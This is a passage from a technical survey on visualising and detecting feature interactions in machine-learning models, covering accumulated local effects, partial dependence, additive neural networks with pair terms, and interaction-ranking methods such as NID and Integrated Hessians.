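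The finished ALE surface shows only the interaction, unlike a slice or a two-way partial dependence surface. Apley gives an example of how this can mislead. A boosted-tree model predicted whether each of 30,162 people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. Between 35 and 80 working hours a week, the ALE surface for age and hours fell by 0.5 log-odds for 75-year-olds, which looks as though longer hours lowered their chance of a high income. After adding the main effect of hours, the total rose by about 0.6. The fall in the surface meant only that longer hours raised the log-odds less for 75-year-olds than for younger people.

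ALE also requires less computation for a single pair, because it needs four evaluations per case however fine the grid is. In the census example, the ALE interaction plot took about 15 seconds on a laptop with 50 intervals per feature. Partial dependence took about 35 minutes with only 20 values per feature, and the two methods gave nearly identical pictures.

### Two features that are always equal

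The methods agree much less when features are strongly correlated. An extreme case is $F = x_1x_2$, where $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data and both are uniform between 0 and 1. There are three reasonable curves for $x_1$:

| Curve | Value at $x$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | $x/2$ | What would the average prediction be if someone set $x_1$ to $x$ in every case and left $x_2$ alone? |
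| ALE, before centring | $x^2/2$ | As one moves up through the real cases, how much do the changes in $x_1$ alone add to the prediction? |
| Average observed prediction | $x^2$ | What does the network predict for real cases with $x_1 = x$? |

The partial dependence curve is $x/2$, because the average of $x_2$ is 1/2. For ALE, the slope of $F$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$. Cases near $x_1 = z$ have $x_2 = z$, so the accumulated effect is $\int_0^x z\,dz = x^2/2$. The average observed prediction at $x_1 = x$ is $x^2$, because $x_2$ also equals $x$ there.

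Between 0 and 0.5, the prediction for real cases rises by 0.25. ALE assigns 0.125 to each feature, and the two sum to the observed rise. Partial dependence assigns 0.25 to each, for a total of 0.5, twice the observed rise, because it describes changing one feature while the other stays fixed. The observed average assigns the whole rise to $x_1$ and would assign it all again to $x_2$. This average describes the cases correctly but cannot separate the two features' effects.

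The interaction surfaces also differ. Subtracting the partial dependence curves from $x_1x_2$ leaves the saddle $(x_1 - \tfrac12)(x_2 - \tfrac12)$, apart from a constant. The ALE surface is $-\tfrac12(x_1 - x_2)^2$, which is zero for every real case because the two ALE curves add up to $x^2$. The two surfaces have identical four-corner differences. However, $H^2$ is 1/16 here and 1/7 for independent features, even though $F$ is the same function.

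Apley discusses a milder version with two correlated normal features. The partial dependence curve is flat and the ALE curve is a parabola. Apley thinks it is unclear which is more meaningful. When the interaction is this strong, neither curve makes much sense without the pair surface.

### Predictions for cases that never occur

The main objection to partial dependence, which Friedman raised, is that it relies on combinations of values that hardly ever occur. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Setting pregnancy to "yes" in every record produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women, and the plot averages the predictions for both. ICE curves and slices can involve the same impossible records.

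Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, and trained small neural networks and random forests on it. When all ten features were independent, both kinds of model ranked them correctly. When two of them had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance, a score that relies on the same kind of artificial record, ranked those two above others with equal weights. The networks' ICE curves also deviated far from the true straight lines. Linear regression avoided these errors because it extended the correct slope into the regions without data. The errors therefore came from how the flexible models extrapolated, since the averaging formula was harmless when the model extrapolated correctly.

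A network can fail in this way even when its predictions are nearly as accurate as possible. Apley generated 200 cases in which two features were nearly equal and the outcome was $x_1 + x_2^2$ plus noise, then repeated this 50 times with new data and a new network. The networks explained between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variance in cross-validation, against a theoretical limit of about 97.2%. Every ALE curve was close to the truth, but many of the partial dependence curves were so far off that Apley considered them of little use.

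Greying out the cells of a pair surface that have no patients does not solve the problem, because even a cell full of real patients averages the network's output over everyone's P/F ratio, including ratios that never occur at that age and pressure. The heatmap does not show this. The network's outputs for input combinations absent from the data can make these plots misleading without affecting its accuracy on real cases.

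The objection is still current. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, apply it to importance scores and propose replacements, including restricted designs for ALE plots. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, list highly correlated inputs among the conditions that often cause problems for explanation methods in engineering.

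One defense of partial dependence is that the network does return these predictions. If it gives absurd risks for 20-year-olds with very high blood pressure, a hospital may want to know before such a patient arrives. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, prefer to avoid extrapolation but accept part of this argument. They treat the fitted model as a given function to be interpreted, and attribute its faults to the model rather than to the method that explains it. They also note that a correlation in the training data may not last. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are almost exact opposites in the data, the sum $x_1 + x_2$ hardly varies, and one might conclude that neither feature matters, but both will matter to someone who later controls them independently.

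Which argument is stronger depends on the purpose of the plot. One has to evaluate a network at an unusual input to learn how it treats that input, and a slice shows the result without averaging. But predictions for impossible patients are useless for learning about real ones, and averaging them with sensible predictions is worse because the reader can no longer tell the two apart.

### Empty cells and the choice of intervals

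ALE largely avoids extrapolation by moving each case no farther than the edges of its own cell, so it can't measure a local effect in a cell without cases. Apley gives an empty cell the value of the nearest occupied one and marks it with a black rectangle. In the census example, 50 intervals per feature made 2,500 cells with about 12 people each on average, and some were empty. If two features are always equal, only 50 of the 2,500 cells contain cases, and the values in the rest are assumed.

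Because the cell values are accumulated, an error in one cell shifts every cell above it and to its right before the main effects are subtracted, so sparse data in one corner can distort the surface elsewhere. Wider intervals put more cases in each cell, but they blur detail and move each case farther from where it was observed. Apley asks only for a "sufficiently fine" division, so it is sensible to redraw the surface with several interval widths.

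An ALE curve also does not show how the prediction for a single case changes as a feature moves a long distance, because the curve adds up small changes computed from different cases. For example, if $F = x_1x_2$ and the two features are equal in the data, the curve rises by 0.5 as $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1. For a case whose $x_2$ stays at 0.2, the same change in $x_1$ raises the prediction by only 0.2.

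### Fitting a table to the network's predictions

One alternative that Hooker and Mentch recommend is distillation, which fits a simpler model to the network's predictions. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ORACLE*, do this with the kind of table that engineers use to analyze factorial experiments, where each factor has a few set levels. They divide each feature into a few bins and give the table a constant, an entry for each feature's bins, and an entry for each combination of two features' bins. They fit these entries by least squares to the network's predictions on real inputs. They then centre each pair's table so that every row and column sums to zero, and show it as a heatmap of the interaction.

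As printed, the centring algorithm removes row and column averages from the pair tables but does not add them to the main effects, whereas purification does add them. The difference disappears if the fitted tables already have zero averages, and skipping the step barely changed the scores in a test by Kim and colleagues.

They tested the method on three regression problems: an artificial one with five two-level factors, measurements of aerofoil noise (five inputs), and kin8nm, a benchmark with about 8,000 cases and eight inputs. They compared it with five methods based on Shapley values, which score features by their average contribution when added to different groups of other features. Two more tests used features that a network had extracted from images (CIFAR-10) or news articles (AG News). The ranking score below measures how well a method picks out the five strongest pairs, with 1 as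 perfect. Hotspot overlap compares the tenth of cells where the interaction is strongest with the corresponding cells in a reference surface.

| Data | ORACLE, ranking | Best Shapley method, ranking | ORACLE, hotspot overlap | Best Shapley method, hotspot overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level factors | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Aerofoil noise | 0.909 | 0.799 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| kin8nm | 0.992 | 0.945 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
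| Image features | 0.719 | 0.926 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Text features | 0.812 | 0.965 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

ORACLE ranked pairs well on the tabular problems, though its 95% intervals overlapped those of the best Shapley method on aerofoil noise and kin8nm. All five Shapley methods ranked pairs better than ORACLE on the image and text features. Kim and colleagues attribute this to features that mix many meanings, which a few bins per feature describe poorly.

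The overlap scores, which matter more for reading the heatmaps, are low. The zero for two-level factors is uninformative, because an interaction between two such factors has the same size in all four cells and so has no hotspot. But the overlap was only 0.20 on the aerofoil data. In a separate test, increasing the number of bins from five to nine cut the overlap from 0.23 to 0.09, because the cases were spread too thinly across the cells.

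Kim and colleagues calculate the reference surfaces by taking the average prediction at each pair of values and subtracting the averages for each feature alone. This formula is correct for independent features but creates a false interaction when an additive function has correlated features. The test with two-level factors is sound because those factors are independent. Where features are correlated, a high score may partly reflect agreement with a flawed reference. A simpler variant, which handled each pair separately by averaging predictions within cells, ranked the aerofoil pairs better than the full method (0.986 against 0.909). This is unsurprising because the reference is built from such averages.

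### Interactions around one case

*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) avoids artificial inputs, such as one with July as the month and winter as the season, which partial dependence could produce by changing the month alone. The interactive tool starts from one case and the curve of average predictions for a single feature. In the paper's example, which predicts bicycle rentals by hour of the day, the curve for all days peaks at rush hour. If the chosen case fell on a winter weekend, adding the day of the week produces a second curve from weekend data, with a single afternoon peak. Adding the season then narrows the data to winter weekends.

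Exact matches soon run out, so the tool uses the 5% of cases most similar to the chosen one on the added features, or 50 cases if that is more. It includes all nearly identical cases even if they exceed 5%. Separate plots show how similar the selected cases are. Because each step adds a curve instead of an axis, the display can show interactions among more than two features. For a 30-year-old woman on the Titanic, it showed a much higher predicted chance of survival than for passengers in general, especially in first class. Every point comes from real passengers, so the tool could also plot their actual survival, which showed that the model had underestimated the chances of such women.

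These curves average observed predictions, like $x^2$ in the example of equal features, so they include the effects of anything correlated with the plotted feature. Kleinau and colleagues acknowledge that their curve for passenger class probably also reflects other advantages of first-class travellers. An optional view separates a constant shift, which they call the main effect of the added feature, from the remaining interaction. When an additive function has correlated features, this calculation produces the same kind of false interaction as the reference surfaces for ORACLE. It is safer to read the curves as descriptions of what the model predicts for similar cases.

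Five machine-learning experts tried the tool and gave it an average usability score of 82 out of 100. They quickly grasped the idea of narrowing the data. All five struggled with the view that separates main effects from interactions, and only three eventually felt they understood it.

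## Networks in which each interaction surface is part of the model

A designer can avoid the choice among slices, partial dependence and accumulated local effects by giving each pair of features its own term in the network. The neural additive model then becomes

$$F(x) = \beta + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)\in P} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j),$$

where $P$ is the list of pairs that have a term and each $f_{ij}$ is a small network with two inputs. A line plot of every $f_i$ and a heatmap of every $f_{ij}$ show the whole model.

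### Reading a prediction off the plots

An invented version of the intensive-care model has three curves and one heatmap, which covers age and blood pressure together. A patient is 78 years old, with a systolic pressure of 190 and a P/F ratio of 180. A doctor reads the patient's contribution from each plot and adds up the four contributions. The last column repeats the sum for a patient who is identical except for a pressure of 120.

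| Term | Pressure 190 | Pressure 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Age curve at 78 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Pressure curve | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| P/F curve at 180 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Age–pressure heatmap | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Score (log-odds) | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Risk of death | 40% | 23% |

Of the 0.8 difference between the scores, 0.5 comes from the pressure curve and would be the same at any age, while 0.3 comes from the heatmap and applies to 78-year-olds. This difference compares two patients and does not predict what would happen if a doctor lowered the first patient's pressure. Agarwal and colleagues likewise say that their plots show exactly how the model predicts, but not why it learned what it did or what an intervention would do.

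### Training a neural additive model

In each training step of the original neural additive model, every network reads its own feature for a batch of patients, the outputs and the constant add up to a score, and the prediction error then adjusts the weights of all the networks at once. The quantity that training reduces is

$$\text{average}\Big[\,\ell(y, F(x)) + \frac{\lambda_1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x_k)^2\Big] + \lambda_2 \gamma,$$

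where $\ell$ is the prediction error, $K$ is the number of features and $\gamma$ measures the size of the weights. The middle term keeps each curve near zero unless the data give a reason for it to move. Agarwal and colleagues also switch off random units during training, and sometimes whole feature networks.

Agarwal and colleagues wanted curves that could jump, because medical data often contain thresholds, but they found that ordinary networks fit jumps poorly. In one test they took 100 evenly spaced input values, gave each its own random probability, and drew 100 yes-or-no outcomes at each value. A network with 1,024 ReLU units still fitted a fairly smooth curve after 10,000 passes over the data. They proposed the ExU unit, which computes $e^w(x-b)$ before applying a capped ReLU. A weight of 4 gives a slope of about 55, so small changes in the weight can produce a very steep step. A network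 of ExU units followed the jumps closely. The test measured only the ability to fit a jagged curve, and they stress that on real data such networks need strong regularization to avoid fitting noise.

Besides the intensive-care and housing data, the additive model was tested on credit scores and card fraud. Its error on credit scores was about 5% larger than an unrestricted network's (3.49 against 3.32), and on fraud the two performed about equally, with AUCs of 0.980 and 0.978. These results are for ensembles. Averaging additive models gives another additive model, whose curves are the averages of the members' curves, so an ensemble is as easy to read as a single model.

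### GAMI-Net

Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020), in *GAMI-Net*, added a network for each chosen pair and trained the model in three stages:

1. Train all the one-feature networks, rank them by the variance of their outputs, and keep only as many as improve predictions on held-out data.
2. Rank candidate pairs by how well small trees built on each pair predict the remaining errors. Train networks for up to 20 of them while the one-feature networks stay fixed, then prune the pairs in the same way.
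3. Retrain everything that survived together, because pruning and separate training can leave the terms badly matched.

GAMI-Net considers a pair of features only if at least one of them kept its own curve, a rule statisticians call weak heredity. The rule shortens the search, and Yang and colleagues cite a survey of published factorial experiments in its support. In *Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions*, Hung, Lin and Calhoun (2025) object that heredity rules miss pure interactions. In XOR, for instance, neither feature has a main effect, so GAMI-Net would discard both curves and never consider the pair. Hung and colleagues acknowledge, though, that such perfect cancellation is rare in real data, where features are correlated and distributions are seldom symmetric. When Yang and colleagues dropped the rule in three tests, accuracy barely changed.

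The last ingredient is a penalty for what they call marginal clarity. For a feature $j$ and a pair $(j,k)$, it is

$$\Omega_{j,jk} = \Big|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{cases}} f_j(x_j)\, f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)\Big|.$$

The training loss is the prediction error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of these terms. The penalty is large when a heatmap's values rise and fall with the curve for one of its features, which suggests that the same effect is split between the two. Purification achieves a similar but stricter separation after training.

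In the first test, only six of the 100 features affected the outcome, which also included random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 cases, GAMI-Net's error was 1.04, close to the lowest possible, compared with 2.62 for an unrestricted network and 1.63 for XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees. GAMI-Net kept exactly the six correct curves and two correct heatmaps. The test favoured GAMI-Net because the true function was a sum of one- and two-feature terms. The unrestricted network was also small, with layers of 40 and 20 units.

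Results on real data were mixed. For 45,211 customers of a bank, GAMI-Net predicted who would open a term deposit slightly better than the unrestricted network (AUC 0.933 against 0.923). For hourly bicycle rentals, a model with curves alone had an error of 100 bicycles, GAMI-Net 54 and the unrestricted network 43. Adding pair terms closed about four fifths of the gap between the curves-only model and the unrestricted network, and the rest presumably involves three or more features. These results are from 2020, but later studies with other designs have found much the same pattern.

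The bicycle data also show why readers need the heatmaps as well as the curves. In a worked example from *GAMI-Net*, part of the documentation for the Python toolbox PiML, the curve for hour of the day contributed little to one prediction. But the heatmaps pairing hour with working day, wind speed and weekday all lowered the prediction, which made hour the second most important feature for that case.

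### NODE-GA2M

GAMI-Net selects its pairs in a separate step. *NODE-GAM* (Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, 2021) instead selects them during training, using differentiable decision trees. An ordinary tree sends each case left or right at a threshold. A differentiable tree makes this split gradual, so the gradient methods that train neural networks can train it too.

In the pair version, NODE-GA2M, each tree has two gates that eventually limit it to two features. At first, each gate passes on a weighted average of all the features. As a setting called the temperature falls during training, one feature's weight approaches 1 and the rest approach 0. Adding up all the trees that settled on the same pair gives that pair's heatmap. Chang and colleagues also improved accuracy by first training the model on the features without the outcomes, which is impossible for additive models made of ordinary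 trees.

### One ellipse per heatmap

Heatmaps from these models are exact but can be hard to read. In *BAM*, Atsushi Koike argues that the irregular contours and sharp local changes in existing pair models prevent people from checking the models against what they know. Koike therefore allows only one shape, a single smooth peak or valley with roughly elliptical contours. Eight numbers describe each peak or valley: its height, the two coordinates of its centre, its angle, and its width in each of four directions from the centre. The model selects features with the same kind of gates as NODE-GA2M. It has no separate single-feature curves, but a component becomes a curve if both of its gates select the same feature.

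A version with three components predicted survival on the Titanic. The first component has a peak for women in first class, the second has a valley for older passengers in third class, and the third has a smaller peak for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, who died, the constant and the three components were −0.010, 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. They add up to about −1.92, which corresponds to a 13% chance of survival. Nearly all of that sum comes from the component for age and class.

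BAM's simplicity can reduce its accuracy. With 15 components, its error on bicycle rentals was 66, far better than the 100 for two models that used only curves, but worse than the 49 for boosted trees with unrestricted pair terms. A deep network and XGBoost had errors of 56 and 41, not necessarily in that order. On California house prices, BAM's error was 0.589, while the deep network and XGBoost were both close to 0.5. In predicting diabetes from a balanced set of 70,692 health records, all three had AUCs within 0.001 of each other.

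A BAM heatmap also mixes main effects with interactions, so it is not an interaction surface in the functional ANOVA sense. A peak at first-class women, for example, raises the average for all women and for everyone in first class, which adds two main effects to the interaction. The heatmap shows which groups the model favours, but a reader who wants to know whether sex matters more in first class would first have to purify the sum of the components. Training was also sensitive to its random starting point, so the experiments used the model with the lowest training error from ten runs. Another run could presumably find different ellipses that predict about as well.

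### Curves that multiply

Pair terms leave out interactions among three or more features. Wang (2025), in *Multiplicative-Additive Constrained Models*, includes some of them without drawing any surfaces, by giving each feature two curves:

$$F(x) = \prod_i m_i(x_i) + \sum_i a_i(x_i).$$

The additive curves $a_i$ show the features' separate effects, and the product of the multiplicative curves $m_i$ lets all the features act jointly. With the other features fixed, the contribution of $x_i$ is $\alpha\, m_i(x_i) + a_i(x_i)$, where $\alpha$ is the product of the other features' multiplicative curves. Wang plots this contribution for ten values of $\alpha$, so each feature has ten curves instead of one. In tests on house prices and on nitrogen levels in a Chinese river, the model was more accurate than neural additive models but less accurate than an unrestricted network.

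The product can make the plots misleading in a new way. Multiplying $m_1$ by 100,000 and dividing $m_2$ by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged but changes whether $x_1$ or $x_2$ seems to dominate. Wang rescales each multiplicative curve to equal 1 at an input of zero and collects the constants in front, which works as long as no curve is zero at that input. Because the form has only one product, it also cannot represent $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, which a model with two pair terms represents exactly.

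### A range of effects for each value

*Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) keeps one plot per feature but turns the curve into a band. Each feature has several small networks, called experts, that take only that feature as input. A gate takes all the features as input and sets the weight of each expert, with each feature's weights summing to one. The prediction is still a sum with one contribution per feature, but the contribution of age, for example, can now depend on blood pressure. The edges of the band are the highest and lowest expert outputs at each value, so they limit the feature's effect for any patient, including patients unlike those in the data.

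The band shows how much the feature's effect varies with the other features. Although it looks like an uncertainty band, it can be wide even when the data determine the function completely.

For example, $x_1$ could have two experts with outputs $x_1$ and $-x_1$, which the gate weights by $(1+x_2)/2$ and $(1-x_2)/2$, with $x_2$ between −1 and 1. The weighted sum is the interaction $x_1x_2$. The plot for $x_1$ is shaped like a bow tie, and the plot for $x_2$ can be flat at zero, although both features matter equally. Swapping their roles exchanges the plots without changing the predictions. Each contribution is exact for a given case, but a reader cannot work out a prediction from the plots alone because they do not show the gate's weights. At $x_1 = 0.8$, the contribution can be anywhere from −0.8 to 0.8, depending on those weights.

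A penalty on disagreement among the experts narrows the bands. On California house prices, the error was 0.451 with a weak penalty, 0.515 with one a hundred times stronger, and 0.582 when the penalty was strong enough to make the model fully additive. Xiong and colleagues compared several designs on six datasets, including these three:

| Model | What a reader inspects | House prices, error | Intensive-care deaths, AUC | Song year, squared error |
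|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | – | 0.501 | 0.835 | 78.5 |
| NODE (unrestricted trees) | – | 0.523 | 0.843 | 76.2 |
| XGBoost | – | 0.443 | 0.844 | 78.5 |
| Neural additive model | Curves | 0.572 | 0.834 | 85.3 |
| The same with pair terms | Curves and heatmaps | 0.492 | 0.843 | 79.8 |
| NODE-GA2M | Curves and heatmaps | 0.476 | 0.846 | 79.6 |
| Neural Additive Experts | Bands | 0.451 | 0.847 | 78.7 |

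The intensive-care scores vary by about 0.01 between test runs, which is too much to tell the models apart. On the other two datasets, adding pair terms closed most or all of the performance gap between the plain additive model and an ordinary network. However, small differences between designs deserve little weight because preprocessing can also change the scores. NODE-GA2M's error on house prices was 0.538 instead of 0.476 in the experiments for *BAM*, which left out NODE-GA2M's default preprocessing.

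### Nested surfaces

The interpretable architecture networks of Zhang and Apley take another route to showing every input. As described earlier, they write a function as $g(x_j, h)$, where $h$ summarizes the remaining features. The full method applies the same step to $h$, then to the summary inside $h$, and so on:

$$F = g_1(x_1, h_1), \qquad h_1 = g_2(x_2, h_2), \qquad h_2 = g_3(x_3, h_3), \ \ldots$$

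With $d$ features this gives $d-1$ surfaces, which one network fits jointly. To find a prediction, a reader starts at the innermost surface, which has two real features on its axes, and carries each result to the next surface out.

A reader can also work backward through the surfaces, from an output value to inputs that produce it. Zhang and Apley use the example $(5x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 - 4.5)^2$, with every input between 0 and 1. The outermost surface is highest at two corners, one of which has $x_1 = 0$ and $h_1 = 1.5$. The second surface, which gives $h_1$, reaches 1.5 where $x_5 = 0$ and $h_2 = 2$. The third reaches 2 where $x_4 = 0$ and $h_3 = -0.5$, and the last reaches −0.5 where $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 0. The surfaces therefore correctly show a maximum where all the inputs are 0. Working backward from the other corner gives the second maximum, where all the inputs are 1.

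The order of the features matters, and the method chooses it using the function's gradient. If $F = g(x_1, h)$, where $h$ depends only on the other features, then the gradient with respect to those features is always parallel to the gradient of $h$. Changing $x_1$ can therefore change its length or reverse it, but cannot otherwise change its direction. The algorithm chooses the feature that comes closest to meeting this condition as the first, and repeats the test for each level.

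When many features act through weighted sums, the method can group them so that it needs fewer surfaces. In a test on a standard eight-input formula for water flow through a borehole, three surfaces reproduced 99.99% of the variance on a million random test points. The first surface used the difference between the water levels in two aquifers, which is how those inputs enter the formula. The formula was an easy case, since a linear model already reached 94.7%.

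Nested surfaces can include interactions of any order, and Zhang and Apley prove that they can approximate any continuous function on a box as closely as desired. In practice, some choices of the first feature require an $h$ too complicated to fit or plot. The inner surfaces are also not unique, because one can rescale $h_1$ and adjust $g_1$ to compensate. It also takes work to see how two features interact when they enter at different levels. If age is on the first surface and blood pressure is on the fourth, a reader has to follow the effect of blood pressure through all the surfaces between them.

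The main obstacle to medical use is that Zhang and Apley designed the method for data from computer simulations, where every combination of inputs is meaningful and the analyst can generate as many cases as needed. They warn that with correlated observational data, their current approach would have to extrapolate into regions with few cases, making the interpretations unreliable.

### What exactness means

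The plots of an additive model with pair terms are exact in the sense that their values add up to the model's prediction for any input, with no approximation beyond the resolution of the plots. People can therefore edit the model by changing its plots. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a model on the Broward County reoffending data, its curve for race gave Black defendants a higher predicted risk than white or Asian defendants. Setting that curve to zero removes its contribution from every prediction.

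Even when a model's output is the exact sum of its terms, an effect can be divided among those terms in different ways. Yang and colleagues trained GAMI-Net on the bank data with different weights on the clarity penalty. At a weight of 0.0001, the AUC was 0.933 and the measured overlap between curves and heatmaps was 1.51. At a weight of 0.1, the AUC was the same but the overlap was 0.03. Two analysts could therefore publish equally accurate models with quite different plots, even though each set of plots represents its own model exactly. Heavier penalties lowered the AUC, which fell steadily from 0.930 at a weight of 0.2 to 0.919 at a weight of 1.

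A heatmap with a penalty of zero may still not be a pure interaction, because a zero penalty means only that the heatmap is uncorrelated with the curves of its features. For example, if the age curve is a straight line and ages are spread evenly, a U-shaped effect of age is uncorrelated with the line and can stay in the age–pressure heatmap without penalty. If the first stage pruned a feature's curve, no penalty applies to that feature, and the heatmap may contain its entire main effect. Purifying the finished model removes both problems.

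Fine detail in a curve can depend on the type of unit. On the intensive-care data, ExU units gave visibly jumpier curves than ordinary units, but both kinds of model had an AUC of about 0.829. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to establish that a particular small drop in risk is real, and a doctor's knowledge of treatment thresholds may be better evidence. But jumps are not always noise, since models with ExU units scored 0.980 on the fraud data and those with ordinary units scored about 0.974.

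Correlated features cause a problem that purification does not solve. Suppose a hospital records blood pressure with both a cuff and an arterial line, and the two readings always agree. If the risk score should rise by 1 for some increase in pressure, the cuff curve can rise by 1 while the arterial curve stays flat, or each can rise by 0.5. The cuff curve can also rise by 3 while the arterial curve falls by 2. All three models make the same predictions for real patients, but the third model's plot, though exact, shows the risk score falling as arterial pressure rises.

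Training settings influence which version appears. The penalty on the size of the curves favours the even split, because $0.5^2 + 0.5^2$ is smaller than $1^2 + 0^2$ and much smaller than $3^2 + 2^2$. Switching off whole feature networks at random also spreads an effect across correlated features, since any one of them may be missing during training. Agarwal and colleagues introduced this technique partly for that reason, but when they tuned their models for accuracy, the best switch-off rate was zero for four of the five datasets.

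This also limits what editing the curves can achieve. Agarwal and colleagues advise keeping race in the model during training and removing its curve afterwards, because a model trained without race can learn the same bias through features correlated with race. But including race in training does not determine how the effect is divided among the correlated features, so some of it may be in the other features' curves and would remain after the race curve is set to zero.

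## Choosing which pairs to show when there are too many

The number of possible heatmaps grows much faster than the number of features. With $n$ features there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 10 features give 45 pairs and 100 features give 4,950. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features (a red, green and blue value for each pixel) and therefore about 4.7 million pairs.

### Computing, fitting and reading

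A partial dependence surface on a 50 by 50 grid, averaged over 1,000 cases, requires 2.5 million predictions. At a million predictions per second, computing every surface would take about three and a half hours for 100 features and 136 days for the image. Accumulated local effects require only 4,000 predictions per pair, which reduces these times to 20 seconds and about five hours. Computing time is therefore often the easiest part of the problem to reduce.

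Fitting is harder, because the more candidate pairs there are, the more of them can seem to interact by chance. If none of the 4,950 pairs interacts and an analyst tests each one with a 5% chance of a false positive, about 250 will still seem to interact. An additive network that picks its own pairs has the same problem, since it can pick pairs that happen to fit the noise.

Finally, someone has to read the heatmaps. At ten seconds each, 4,950 heatmaps take almost 14 hours, and 4.7 million take a year and a half without a break. A good ranking of the pairs helps with all three problems, as long as the ranking takes little computation.

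### Scores from the first layer of weights

*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* introduced Neural Interaction Detection (NID), which ranks pairs without computing any surface. Interactions start at hidden units that combine several features, so NID looks for first-layer units that give weight to both features of a pair and also affect the output:

$$\omega_{12} = \sum_s z_s \min\big(|w_{s1}|, |w_{s2}|\big).$$

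Here $w_{s1}$ and $w_{s2}$ are the weights that connect the two features to unit $s$, and $z_s$ is the unit's influence. To find $z_s$, one multiplies the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output and adds up the products over all paths.

Suppose one unit has weights of 2 for age, −1.5 for blood pressure and 0.1 for the P/F ratio, and an influence of 0.5. Another has weights of 0.2, 1 and 0.8, and an influence of 1. Age and blood pressure score 0.5 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.95. Blood pressure and the P/F ratio score 0.85, and age and the P/F ratio score 0.25. The formula uses the smaller absolute weight because a unit with zero weight on one feature cannot combine it with another, however large the other weight is.

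The score can overstate or understate an interaction. The function $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \text{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)$ equals $x_1 + x_2$, which has no interaction, but its score is 2 because taking absolute values keeps the two terms from cancelling. The score is zero when each first-layer unit takes in only one feature, even if a later layer combines the features into a strong interaction.

One version of NID trains small one-feature networks alongside the main network to reduce false interactions, since main effects then need not pass through shared units. The experiments used ten artificial functions of ten features. In the table, AUC measures how well each method's scores separate interacting pairs from non-interacting ones.

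| Method | Average AUC | Function with strong main effects | Function containing $\sqrt{x_8^2+x_9^2+x_{10}^2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way ANOVA tests | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| H-statistic, on a rule-based model | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Additive Groves (tree models with and without the pair) | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| NID, plain network | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| NID, with one-feature networks | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

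The one-feature networks removed the false interactions in the third column but caused a failure in the last column. They approximated the square root by three separate parabolas, so a real interaction disappeared from the main network. The averages may also slightly overstate NID's performance, because the smaller weight was chosen over five other kinds of average using the same ten functions.

NID can also propose larger groups of features. For California house prices, two pairs were typically enough to close 99% of the gap in accuracy between a model with only curves and the full network. Bicycle rentals required 12 groups averaging 4.7 features each. For separating the letters A–M from N–Z using 16 measurements of each letter's image, the only group contained all 16 features. Ranking pairs cannot make that network readable, because nearly all of its pairs interact.

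### Second derivatives along a path

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, build on integrated gradients, a method that divides a prediction among the features. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the case $x$, averages the slope for each feature along the way, and multiplies this average by the distance the feature moved. The result for feature 1 is itself a function of the input, so the method can be applied again to find how much of it is due to feature 2. Janizek and colleagues call this Integrated Hessians:

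$$\Gamma_{12} = (x_1-x_1')(x_2-x_2')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\; \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2}\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)\, d\alpha\, d\beta.$$

For $F = x_1x_2$ and a baseline of zero, the mixed derivative is 1 and the integral is 1/4. So $\Gamma_{12}$ and $\Gamma_{21}$ are each a quarter of $x_1x_2$, and each feature's own effect is another quarter. The four parts add up to the change in output from the baseline, as the parts do for any function. The values depend on the baseline, so Janizek and colleagues average over several baselines taken from the training data.

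Integrated Hessians uses second derivatives along a straight path from a baseline to the case because derivatives at the case alone can miss an interaction. A network trained on XOR can be flat around all four inputs, so its second derivatives there are zero, but it must bend somewhere between them. Integrated Hessians found a strong negative interaction along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The method still misses any bend off the path.

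ReLU networks pose a bigger problem, since their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. After training, Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth curve, SoftPlus:

$$\text{SoftPlus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big).$$

Smoothing the ReLU spreads its bend over a narrow band, where the second derivative is above zero. The network needs no retraining. With a larger $\beta$, the smoothed function follows the ReLU more closely, but the calculation needs more points along the path.

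Each case gives one number per pair, so ranking pairs for a whole dataset requires another step, such as averaging absolute values over many cases. Graphics processors can compute second derivatives for all pairs in parallel, whereas the competing methods need at least one prediction per pair. Integrated Hessians was slower than these methods with five features, but an approximate Shapley method would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours with 500 features and 1,000 cases.

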